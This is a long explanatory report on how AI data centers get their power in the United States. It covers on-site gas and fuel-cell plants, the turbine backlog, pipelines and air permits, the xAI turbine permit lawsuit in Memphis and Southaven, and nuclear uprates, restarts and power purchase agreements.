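The 4.9 GW counts every machine at full output, including spares. If these plants have about the same share of spares as Socrates South, they can deliver around 3.2 GW. That fits SemiAnalysis's forecast of about 3 GW of computing equipment on on-site power by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis also expected American data centers to add 21 GW that year, so most new capacity would still depend on the grid.

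Operating capacity more than doubled between June and November. In June it was just under 2 GW across four projects, with xAI's plants around Memphis making up 1.5 GW. Construction seems to have grown even faster, but part of that increase may come from a change in method. In October, Cleanview began tracking individual machines instead of whole projects (Thomas, 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*).

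These are some of the largest projects outside Memphis, with the latest status that Cleanview or SemiAnalysis gave:

| Project | AI company or tenant | On-site capacity | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI, Oracle | 360 MW of turbines | Operating since January |
| Socrates North and South, Ohio | Meta | 400 MW delivered | Due by the third quarter |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | OpenAI, Oracle | About 2.5 GW of engines | About to start in September |
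| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | OpenAI, Oracle | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Air permit on hold in September |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google | 933 MW of turbines | Planned for 2027 |
| Pecos, Texas | Microsoft | 2 GW of gas | Announced in June |
| GW Ranch, Texas | Amazon | 7.65 GW of turbines | Land clearing in July |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | Amazon in talks | 4.5 GW of turbines | No signed tenant in August |

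Other trackers report larger totals because they count different things. In August 2026, Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide, counted 189 GW of gas plants in development for data centers, but that total includes plants that supply data centers through the grid. It counted 16.9 GW under construction, close to Cleanview's figure. SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders in September. An order is better evidence than a press release, but some buyers have no site and hope to resell their place in line.

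Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects* cites Thomas, who says about 30% of proposed American gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 35 GW of the 115 GW would reach operation. AI companies may do better than the average developer because they have more money and a stronger reason to hurry, or worse because so many of them are seeking equipment from the same factories.

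### The wait for turbines

In July 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 GW of gas turbines and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Building them all would take almost five years at 24 GW a year, the rate the company has promised to reach. An S&P Global article on American electricity demand puts gas turbine orders at 51 GW in 2025, up from 11 GW a year or less over a long period through 2023.

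Turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because orders collapsed after the last boom. GE had shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001. The blades are hard to make too, because they have to be cast from alloys that can survive the heat. Four Western companies cast most of them, and those companies also supply the jet engine industry.

Developers have turned to piston engines, which need fewer rare alloys than turbines and are in less demand from utilities. Martos found that the engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled to 45 GW in the first half of 2026. INNIO, which makes the engines at Stargate Frontier, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030. The turbine shortage therefore seriously limits large, efficient plants but has less effect on on-site power as a whole. More than half of the data center projects in Martos's count still had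 no named supplier for their engines or turbines.

Some developers can't raise the money to generate their own power, whether or not they could get the equipment. Applying for a grid connection has often cost a few million dollars at most, while an off-grid site needs billions for its power plant. Lenders want the developer to have a tenant first, and the tenant wants a credible schedule, which the developer can't offer without paying deposits on equipment. A company like Amazon can avoid this problem by using its own cash.

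### Pipelines and air permits

A plant also needs a firm gas contract, which guarantees delivery when the pipeline is full. A developer can build a pipeline within Texas with approval mainly from the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. Crusoe filed for its own pipeline to the Abilene plant.

OpenAI and Oracle avoided a grid connection for Project Jupiter, but its gas supply depends on an interstate pipeline that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. The pipeline was due to open on August 15, 2026, but that date passed before it had an approved route. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May.

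Jupiter also shows how an air permit can force a redesign. Under federal rules, a plant of this type usually faces a full review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. With good emission controls, a plant running nonstop reaches that threshold at about 259 MW. At a steady 500 MW, it would emit about 480 tons a year, so most large campuses either go through the review or accept limits on how much their plants run.

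The developer of Jupiter split its turbines between two plants and asked for a cap just under 250 tons on each. After more than 7,000 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. But the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding in August and refused in September to let it resume.

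The Nebius site in New Jersey had similar trouble. Seven of the nine deliveries under its Microsoft contract depended on a 400 MW gas plant that struggled to get an air permit, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Nebius has since ordered fuel cells as well.

Developers can also get permits quickly. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks, for a $900 fee. Some developers now choose a state for its permit rules. Texas accounts for 77 GW of the 189 GW in Global Energy Monitor's count.

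### Which approvals remain

On-site power removes the approvals that have caused the longest waits, and makes some of the others harder:

| Approval or constraint | For a plant with no grid connection |
|---|---|
| Utility's load study and grid upgrades | Removed |
| Interconnection queue for power plants | Removed |
| Large-load tariff | Removed |
| Zoning and local consent | Remains |
| Air permit | Remains, and becomes harder to get |
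| Gas contract and pipeline approval | Added |
| State approval to build a power plant | Added in some states |
| Transformers, switchgear and electricians | Remains |

Local consent may be getting harder to win. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. State rules vary. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public hearing. Some states have begun to require data centers to bring their own power as a condition of building.

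The first three rows of the table apply again if the site later asks for a grid connection, and most developers seem to want one. Grid power is usually cheaper, and the on-site generators can then serve as backup. Amazon says it designed GW Ranch to move to grid service when it can. Meta's plant in El Paso will run off-grid for its first five years and may then join the local utility's system. One exception is Meta's Ohio campus, which Ontiveros and colleagues say will never connect.

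ERCOT lets a data center with new generation connect under a permanent cap on what it draws from the grid, for example 100 MW for a 1,000 MW site, and supply the rest itself. The data center still needs ERCOT's study, but it can start more of its computing before new transmission lines are ready.

A developer whose site is already running on its own power can wait for the grid. The utility can still set terms for the connection, but a three-year delay now costs the developer some extra fuel and maintenance instead of billions in lost revenue. The threat of delay therefore gives the utility and its regulators much less influence over whether the computing gets built.

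## What did xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven show about air permits?

xAI ran gas turbines without air permits in Memphis in 2024, and a year later it did the same just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Both times, the local regulator accepted that temporary turbines did not need a permit. A federal judge rejected a central part of that argument on October 30, 2026, some 15 months after the first turbines reached Southaven.

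Most of the detailed record comes from xAI's opponents, the civil rights group NAACP and its lawyers at Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). They relied heavily on aerial photographs, public records and emails from xAI's consultant, so their turbine counts are better supported than their claims about harm.

### Colossus 1 in Memphis

An xAI subsidiary leased the Memphis site in March 2024, and the local chamber of commerce announced the project on June 5. The cluster, later called Colossus 1, would need about 150 MW at its peak, but the local utility could supply only a small part of that at first. xAI began installing turbines shortly after the announcement, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), it had 16 turbines by August, with a capacity of about 105 MW. That was about 70% of the cluster's peak demand.

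Residents noticed the turbines and told SELC, which asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's air permits on August 1. The department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines, and it kept adding more while the department considered the request. By the end of March it had 35, with a capacity of 421 MW.

SELC published aerial photographs of all 35 turbines in April. Memphis mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running. On June 17 SELC sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue, and xAI then removed the turbines that its permit application did not cover.

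The health department approved the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, limiting them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It also decided that a company could run temporary turbines without a permit. The NAACP and a local group appealed two weeks later. In December the county's air pollution board heard seven hours of argument, and several members criticized the department's decisions. The board then dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to settle. xAI had run unpermitted turbines for at least ten months, and neither the board nor a court had ruled on whether that was legal.

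### What the law requires before construction

Under the New Source Review program, which Congress created in 1977, a developer must have a permit before building a major source of air pollution. For plants like xAI's, the threshold is 250 tons a year, the same one Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay under. It applies to a plant's "potential to emit," which is calculated as if the plant ran at full capacity all year, unless a legal limit prevents that.

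In an area that meets federal air standards, the developer must show through computer modeling that the plant will not cause a violation, and the public can comment. The agency sets emission limits based on the best available control technology, which means the largest reduction that a plant of that kind can achieve after the agency considers cost and energy use. These steps come before construction because controls are easier to require before the developer has bought the equipment.

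Smaller plants need a construction permit too, under rules that each state writes and EPA approves. EPA's approval makes those rules enforceable in federal court, even if the state agency declines to enforce them.

### Is a turbine on a trailer a vehicle?

The permit rules apply to stationary sources. The Clean Air Act treats cars, trucks and construction machines separately, as mobile sources, and EPA has a related category for "nonroad engines," which includes many portable generators. EPA's rules generally remove a portable engine from that category if it stays in one place for more than 12 months. Someone who rents turbines on trailers and plans to return them within a year can argue that they are nonroad engines and need no construction permit.

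Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* similarly describes xAI's position that the turbines are temporary mobile units. The NAACP responds partly by pointing to their size, as some weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are 100 feet long.

The legal reply is stronger because the Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to EPA's performance standards for stationary sources. Those standards cover gas turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW. The smallest turbines in Southaven generate 13 MW. The standards also define a stationary turbine as one that does not move under its own power, or need to be moved, while it operates, and add that it may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability." On this reading, neither the trailer nor the 12-month limit matters,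 because a turbine of this size was never a nonroad engine.

EPA took much the same view when it revised the performance standards on January 9, 2026. According to SELC, the agency stated in the revision that turbines need permits even if they are portable or temporary. EPA did not then sue xAI, and the company kept adding turbines.

### From 18 turbines to 57 in Southaven

xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, gets power from a gas plant about a mile away in Southaven. Because the plant is in Mississippi, xAI dealt with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) instead of the county department in Memphis.

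An xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site, a former Duke power plant, in July 2025. On July 25, an xAI vice president told MDEQ about the plan to install turbines. Four days later, MDEQ replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt because each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months. The first turbines arrived on August 1.

| Site and date | Turbines without permits | Capacity |
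|---|---|---|
| Memphis, August 2024 | 16 | About 105 MW |
| Memphis, March 2025 | 35 | 421 MW |
| Southaven, October 2025 | 18 | 400 MW |
| Southaven, January 2026 | 27 | At least 495 MW |
| Southaven, April 2026 | 33 | Not given |
| Southaven, mid-May 2026 | 57 | Not given |

The Memphis figure for March 2025 includes any machines covered by the later permit. For Southaven, the 400 MW figure comes from xAI's consultant, while the 495 MW figure uses the NAACP's lower ratings for the same models, so the real increase between October and January was probably larger than 95 MW. The count of 33 comes from the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) also reports the figure of 57. xAI planned to add two more, according to the NAACP filing cited in *Trump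 admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

While the temporary turbines ran, MZX Tech applied in August 2025 for a permit to build a permanent plant at the same address, and it revised the application in January. Hundreds of people came to MDEQ's hearing on February 17, and nobody spoke in favor. MDEQ approved the permit on March 10 or 11. In emails that the NAACP obtained, staff at EPA and MDEQ referred to a "rush to get this permit finalized." SELC has appealed the approval, arguing that MDEQ relied on faulty data.

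The permit allows 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 MW and a limit of 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It covers different makes and models, so the turbines already on the site remained without one. Dividing emissions by capacity shows how much the controls matter:

- Permanent plant: 423 tons ÷ 1,200 MW = 0.35 tons per megawatt
- First 27 temporary turbines: 1,733 tons ÷ 495 MW = 3.5 tons per megawatt

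The second figure is the NAACP's estimate of what the turbines could emit. If it is roughly right, the permanent plant would produce more than twice the power with about a quarter of the pollution.

### How strong is the pollution evidence?

Nitrogen oxides help form smog and fine particles, which can aggravate asthma and heart disease. The air around Southaven was already poor. Monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, where the plant stands, have recorded more ozone than the federal standard allows.

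The NAACP's engineers calculated that the 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and that the 33 present in April could emit 2,508. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the alleged amount later rose to more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of the carcinogen formaldehyde. These figures assume that every turbine runs at full output all year. On October 31, 2025, a thermal camera on a plane showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running.

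The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, comparing the 1,733 tons its 27 turbines could emit in a year with the 743 tons the next largest plant reported. The turbines would have to run at about 43% of their capacity over a year to emit 743 tons. They may well have done so, since a data center needs power around the clock, but the calculation does not prove it.

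MZX Tech's own modeling is harder for xAI to dismiss. Its consultant found that pollution from the permanent plant would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use those levels to decide whether a plant needs closer study, so exceeding one does not mean the air is illegal or unsafe. The NAACP argues that the temporary turbines, with about four times the potential emissions, must affect the same neighborhoods. That seems likely, but the modeled result cannot simply be multiplied by four, because the two sets of turbines have different exhaust stacks.

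SELC also cites two outside studies. The first, which *TIME* reported in August 2025, used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide rose 3% after xAI arrived in Memphis. That is a small change, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the turbines from that of weather, traffic and other factories. The second, by the research firm Empower Analytics, modeled fine particles from more than 40 turbines at Southaven and forecast tens of millions of dollars in health damage. SELC released it three days after the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue over Southaven.

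None of this evidence includes direct measurements of emissions from the turbines' stacks. The NAACP alleges that xAI failed to do the emissions tests required by federal rules on hazardous pollutants, which, if true, would help explain why those measurements are missing. A permit would have required regular testing and reporting.

xAI's answer has been mostly legal. On the pollution itself, its consultant told MDEQ in November 2025 that the smaller turbines ran with selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to break down nitrogen oxides, and that most of the larger ones used water injection, which cools the flame so that less forms. The consultant also said that nine turbines due in December would not run until they had controls. The NAACP accepts that the 14 smallest turbines have the catalyst system, but says the others need it too and that it could cut their emissions by 90%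 or more. It adds that xAI can switch off voluntary controls whenever it likes. A permit would have made them compulsory.

### The lawsuit and the Justice Department

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators do not. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, over the 27 turbines. It claimed that the companies had no state construction permit, lacked a major-source permit and the controls that come with one, and broke the rules on hazardous pollutants. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would shut the turbines down while the case continued.

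On June 15 xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the NAACP had no standing to sue. The Justice Department filed its own motion the same day. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the federal government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it.

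The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) included a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley wrote that xAI's Grok was one of only three AI models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He wrote that it had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during one operation. He warned that limits on energy or computing would severely affect the military's tools. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also asked the court to end the case, citing the state's economy.

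The government did not ask the judge to weigh these claims, however. It argued that the Clean Air Act lets the United States join any citizen suit, that the right to join includes the right to dismiss, and that courts may not review the government's reasons for dismissal. It also argued that Article II of the Constitution reserves the enforcement of federal law to the executive branch. Under that theory, the government could end a citizen suit over an ordinary factory as easily as one over a military supplier.

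The NAACP replied that the law gives EPA's administrator, not the Justice Department, the right to join the case. In July the department said that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported its motion, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*. Six months earlier, EPA had written that such turbines need permits.

xAI made a narrower version of the argument. In a July 24 filing, it said the NAACP was trying to interfere with decisions that Congress had left to regulators, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). Earthjustice takes the opposite view of what citizen suits are for. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), it calls them "an essential backstop" for when regulators fail to act.

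### The October rulings

On September 18 the government appealed without waiting for a decision, treating the judge's silence as a refusal. The appeals court declined to pause the case, and Judge Debra Brown later ruled that the appeal was premature, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). On October 19 Brown ruled that EPA's administrator could join the case but could not end it over the NAACP's objection.

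Within days, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP could sue and that citizen suits are constitutional because the people who bring them "are not exercising the federal government's executive power." She also held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules. xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter. Brown agreed that MDEQ had told the company its position but said this position did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

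The second ruling badly weakens xAI's defense, since the company does not seem to dispute that the turbines were there or that they had no permits. But Brown has not found that xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The amount of pollution, the adequacy of the controls and the size of any penalty are still allegations or open questions. MDEQ's letter could still help xAI argue for a smaller penalty, and a higher court could reverse either ruling.

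The judge had scheduled a hearing on the preliminary injunction for August 24. As of November 22, Earthjustice's page on the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, listed no injunction and nothing after the October 30 ruling.

### Did the permit delay the computing?

The exemption took four days. Every other legal step in Southaven took months:

| Step | Dates | Length |
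|---|---|---|
| MDEQ exempts the temporary turbines | July 25–29, 2025 | 4 days |
| MDEQ reviews the permanent plant | August 22, 2025 – March 10, 2026 | 200 days |
| NAACP gives notice before suing | February 13 – April 14, 2026 | 60 days |
| Court rules on the government's motion | June 15 – October 19, 2026 | 126 days |
| Court rules on xAI's motion | June 15 – October 30, 2026 | 137 days |
| Court considers an injunction | May 6, 2026 – no ruling listed by November 22 | At least 200 days |

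The first 18 turbines were in service by early November 2025, so Colossus 2 had about four months of gas power before MDEQ approved the permanent plant, and longer before anyone could build it. By the time a judge ruled on the mobile-source argument, turbines had powered the data center for about a year. Any turbines on site since August 2025 had by then also exceeded the 12 months that MDEQ's exemption allowed.

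The NAACP could have moved somewhat faster. It waited about three months after neighbors first complained about noise in November, and a claim over a missing major-source permit doesn't legally require 60 days' notice. Filing that claim in December might have saved four months, but the turbines would still have been running for months before a hearing.

Delay also makes an injunction less effective, because xAI needs the temporary turbines only until the permitted ones or the grid can replace them. An injunction in late 2025 could have stopped much of Colossus 2, but one issued after the permanent plant opens would stop very little. The Memphis appeal already became moot before anyone decided it.

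If the court found one violation a day on each of the three claims, xAI would owe penalties of up to $373,000 a day, or $136 million a year. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion a year that 300 MW of computing would bring in at the price in Microsoft's contract with Nebius. If the court instead counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation of a single claim, the maximum penalty would be about $1.2 billion a year, or about a third of that revenue. Even so, a developer in a hurry might reasonably decide to build before getting a permit and pay the penalty.

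In Memphis, the air permit constrained xAI only later, when it removed the extra turbines and accepted limits on the rest. In Southaven, xAI had to wait for a permit for the permanent plant, but it had power in the meantime, so the wait delayed little or no computing. As of late November 2026, the permit requirement had neither held up the temporary turbines nor cost xAI much, although a large penalty or an injunction could change that.

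Both outcomes depended on an agency willing to grant an exemption. In New Mexico, the developer of Project Jupiter had no exemption letter, and the permit process pushed it to replace its turbines with fuel cells and then left it waiting. If Brown's ruling survives an appeal, a letter like MDEQ's will give developers much less protection. Brown was interpreting Mississippi's rules, but they adopt federal rules that many other states share. Lenders now have a reason to ask for a permit before they finance turbines on trailers.

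## How much do nuclear restarts and power purchase deals add, and when?

Nuclear plants run around the clock without the kind of exhaust that led to litigation over xAI's turbines. Since 2024, AI companies have signed contracts for more than 10 GW of nuclear output in the United States. Most of that power comes from reactors that were already running and supplying other customers. Upgrades, restarts and one small new reactor could add about 2.9 GW to the American grid by the end of 2030.

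### How a power purchase agreement works

Power purchase agreements (PPAs) for nuclear plants usually fix a price for 15 or 20 years, so the owner can borrow against the income or justify spending on the plant. They can cover the electricity, the plant's capacity and the right to claim the power as emissions-free. Walmart's agreement for part of the Dresden plant in Illinois covers all three, according to Constellation (2026), the owner of the largest US reactor fleet.

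Owners can also sell capacity alone. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) describes a seven-year sale from a gas plant for about $100 million a year. That is roughly $365 per megawatt-day, 12% above the price in PJM's July auction, so at least one large buyer expects capacity to stay scarce into the 2030s.

Under a physical PPA, the seller delivers electricity to an agreed point on the grid, and a utility carries it to the customer. Under a financial or "virtual" PPA, the two sides exchange only money:

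Buyer's payment = (agreed price − market price) × megawatt-hours generated

Suppose a data center company agrees to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for 400 MW from a distant reactor. In an hour when the market price is $50, the reactor's owner sells the power to the market and the company pays the owner the remaining $30 per megawatt-hour, or $12,000 for the hour. When the market price is $100, the owner pays the company the extra $20 per megawatt-hour, or $8,000 for the hour. The company still buys all its electricity from its local utility.

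Even a physical PPA doesn't send one plant's electricity to one building, because power from every plant mixes on the grid.

### What existing plants can offer

A hypothetical region has 10,000 MW of power plants and a peak demand of 9,800 MW. A new data center needs 400 MW and signs a power purchase agreement (PPA) with a reactor that has run there for 40 years. Peak demand rises to 10,200 MW, leaving the region 200 MW short regardless of who buys the reactor's power. Before the PPA, that power went to other customers, who now need to get it from somewhere else.

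A contract helps if the plant would otherwise have closed. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy 1,121 MW from the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years, starting in June 2027, when a state subsidy ends. KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy* reports that the plant had been in danger of closing when the subsidy ended. Upgrades under the deal will add only 30 MW, according to Constellation (2025), so most of the deal's value to the grid depends on how likely the plant was to close without it. Closure was a plausible risk for Clinton when Meta signed, but it is less plausible for each later deal, since rising demand has made power from a working reactor much easier to sell.

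Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that existing plants have to power AI's early growth because they can supply data centers at once. If every data center had to wait for a new plant, he told investors, "we might as well hand over the keys to China" (Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026)). He is right that a region with spare power can connect customers before it builds anything, but PJM has no spare power. About 890 MW of the roughly 920 MW that Constellation had just sold under new PPAs came from existing plants. In November 2026, the company began offering to combine existing nuclear output with new batteries, generation and demand response (Martucci's *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (2026)). Those additions would increase supply, and some could arrive much sooner than a reactor.

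### Sorting the deals

The main American contracts with AI companies, plus the three restarts, divide as follows:

| Source of power | Main deals | Total | New supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing output | Google–Constellation, 2,700 MW; Meta–Vistra, 2,176 MW; Amazon–Talen, 1,920 MW; Meta–Clinton, about 1,090 MW | 7.9 GW | No |
| Upgrades | Google, 986 MW; Meta, 463 MW; Amazon, 190 MW | 1.6 GW | Yes |
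| Restarts | Crane, Palisades, Duane Arnold | 2.3 GW | Yes |
| New reactors | Google, Amazon and Meta | Up to 6.4 GW | Yes, if built |

An upgrade, or uprate, replaces turbines, steam generators or control systems to get more electricity from a reactor that already has a site, a license and a grid connection. *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation will pay for upgrades at 11 reactors in PJM, adding 890 MW. The first should be ready by 2028. Google's own account, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Peterson Corio, 2026), says the rest will follow before the end of 2032.

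Constellation expects to invest more than $4.3 billion in this work, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. That is more than twice the price of the gas turbines developers install on site, although the reactors' fuel is cheaper. Google also supports 96 MW of upgrades at Georgia Power's plants. Amazon's 20-year agreement will add another 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs, a 1,790 MW plant according to *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant* (Mirza, 2026).

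Oracle's October deal at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin would add no new capacity. Oracle would take part of the plant's output and pay about $300 million of its rising costs, which could limit increases in other customers' bills. The state utility commission still has to approve the deal.

### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves

When an owner closes a reactor for good, it certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that operation has ended and the fuel has been removed from the reactor. The license then no longer allows the owner to load fuel or run the reactor. A restart therefore needs an exemption from that rule, along with license amendments that restore the operating limits and safety requirements of a working plant. The NRC also reviews the environmental effects and inspects the repairs.

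Upgrades can need an amendment too, because the license caps the heat a reactor may produce. The NRC calls any increase above 7% an extended uprate, according to ANS's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*. Google's 890 MW is spread across 11 reactors, an average of 81 MW each, or about 7% of a typical large unit, so some may be extended uprates. An owner that only installs a more efficient turbine gets more electricity from the same heat and may not need a higher cap.

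A developer needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a new reactor and to operate it, and can seek the two separately or in one combined license. The NRC can delay a project on safety grounds, but it does not decide who gets a reactor's electricity, so it cannot favor a hospital over a data center or one AI company over another.

### Three restarts

No American reactor had ever returned to service after closing for decommissioning. Three owners are now trying, with a combined capacity that Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts at 2.25 GW:

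| | Crane (Pennsylvania) | Palisades (Michigan) | Duane Arnold (Iowa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Constellation | Holtec | NextEra |
| Capacity | 835 MW | 805 MW | About 615 MW |
| Closed | 2019 | 2022 | 2020 |
| Buyer | Microsoft | Rural electric cooperatives | Google, for most of it |
| Money | $1.6 billion estimated cost; $1 billion federal loan | $1.52 billion federal loan guarantee | Federal loan of up to $1.9 billion |
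| Latest status | NRC finished environmental review in September 2026 | Fuel loaded; in cold shutdown in November 2026 | NRC approval pending in September 2026 |
| Expected return | 2027 | No date from Holtec | Early 2029 |

Palisades is the restart closest to running, but its power is due to go to cooperatives in the Midwest rather than an AI company. Holtec originally aimed to restart it by the end of 2025. The NRC gave its main approvals that summer, but fuel loading began only at the end of August 2026 (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Fuel loading under way for Palisades restart, Holtec announces*). In September, a fuel assembly tipped over inside the reactor, and Holtec needed a purpose-built machine to retrieve it. The NRC allowed the retrieval in October, around the time it reported findings about the plant's safety work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues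 despite work environment safety findings*).

Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited that month and suggested the plant could be running by late November, but Holtec declined to set a date (EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast* (2026)). By November 30 all 204 fuel assemblies were in place. Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the reactor, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The long gap between approval and operation suggests that a closed plant's condition can affect the restart date more than how quickly its regulator acts.

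Duane Arnold is at an earlier stage. The Energy Department closed its loan in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Regulators had not yet approved the restart, as Stan notes in *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (2026). The loan alone comes to as much as $3,100 per kilowatt. A 2024 estimate put Crane's cost at about $1,900 per kilowatt, close to the price of gas turbines.

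### At Crane, the grid could be slower than the reactor

Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which was not involved in the 1979 partial meltdown at the neighboring Unit 2. When Constellation and Microsoft announced the restart in September 2024, they expected power in 2028, but the work has gone faster than planned. In July 2026, NRC officials said the plant was on track for mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026), and in August Dominguez expected the second half of 2027.

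Constellation has asked the NRC for one exemption and three license amendments so that Crane can run until April 2034, when its old license would have expired. The environmental review went from draft to final finding in less than four months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation will need to renew the license to keep the plant open for all 20 years of Microsoft's contract.

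The grid connection was a bigger problem. PJM agreed that Crane could reconnect in 2027, but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of its power safely might not be finished until after 2030. Crane could therefore have run for three years or more without being able to sell its full output. Constellation's solution was to take over another plant's grid connection rights. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) describes this in detail.

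Constellation owns Eddystone, a plant near Philadelphia where two 380 MW units had been due to close in 2025. Wright kept them open with a series of emergency orders. The units held 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights, which let a plant sell into PJM's capacity market. On June 1, 2026, FERC waived PJM's rules so that Constellation could transfer those rights to Crane. FERC found that the transfer could allow Crane to operate fully before the end of 2030. The Eddystone units can still generate electricity, but they no longer count as capacity.

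The waiver probably gets Microsoft its power sooner, and it required no new construction. It also means that for the first few years, much of the capacity Crane supplies to the capacity market replaces capacity PJM already had from two other units. Few developers could do the same, because it requires FERC's consent and an old plant with rights to spare.

### Amazon, Talen and the Susquehanna plant

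Amazon tried to bypass most of the grid. The Susquehanna plant in northeastern Pennsylvania has two reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,500 MW, and Talen owns 90% of it. In March 2024, Talen sold Amazon a data center campus next to the plant for $650 million and agreed to supply it with up to 960 MW over private wires. This would let Amazon avoid most transmission charges and the wait for a large grid connection.

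The plant's existing agreement with PJM and PPL, the local utility, allowed 300 MW of this direct supply. In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve an amended agreement that would raise the limit to 480 MW. PJM had studied the increase and found that the grid could handle it.

American Electric Power (AEP) and Exelon, which own utilities across PJM, objected. They argued that the data center would still depend on the grid, which keeps the reactors synchronized and balances the system when the reactors stop. If Amazon paid nothing for that support, they said, other customers could pay as much as $140 million more a year. Talen replied that the campus would not draw power from the grid, that equipment would disconnect it if the reactors failed, and that nobody should pay for wires they don't use.

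AEP and Exelon had a financial interest, since their utilities earn money from transmission, but their argument that the data center would depend on the grid was sound. Reactors need regular refueling, and even Constellation's well-run fleet operated at 93% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The more a data center relies on the grid to cover such gaps, the weaker its case for paying nothing. The $140 million estimate was more open to dispute, because it was based on the assumption that Amazon would otherwise have bought the same amount of power through the grid at the usual rates.

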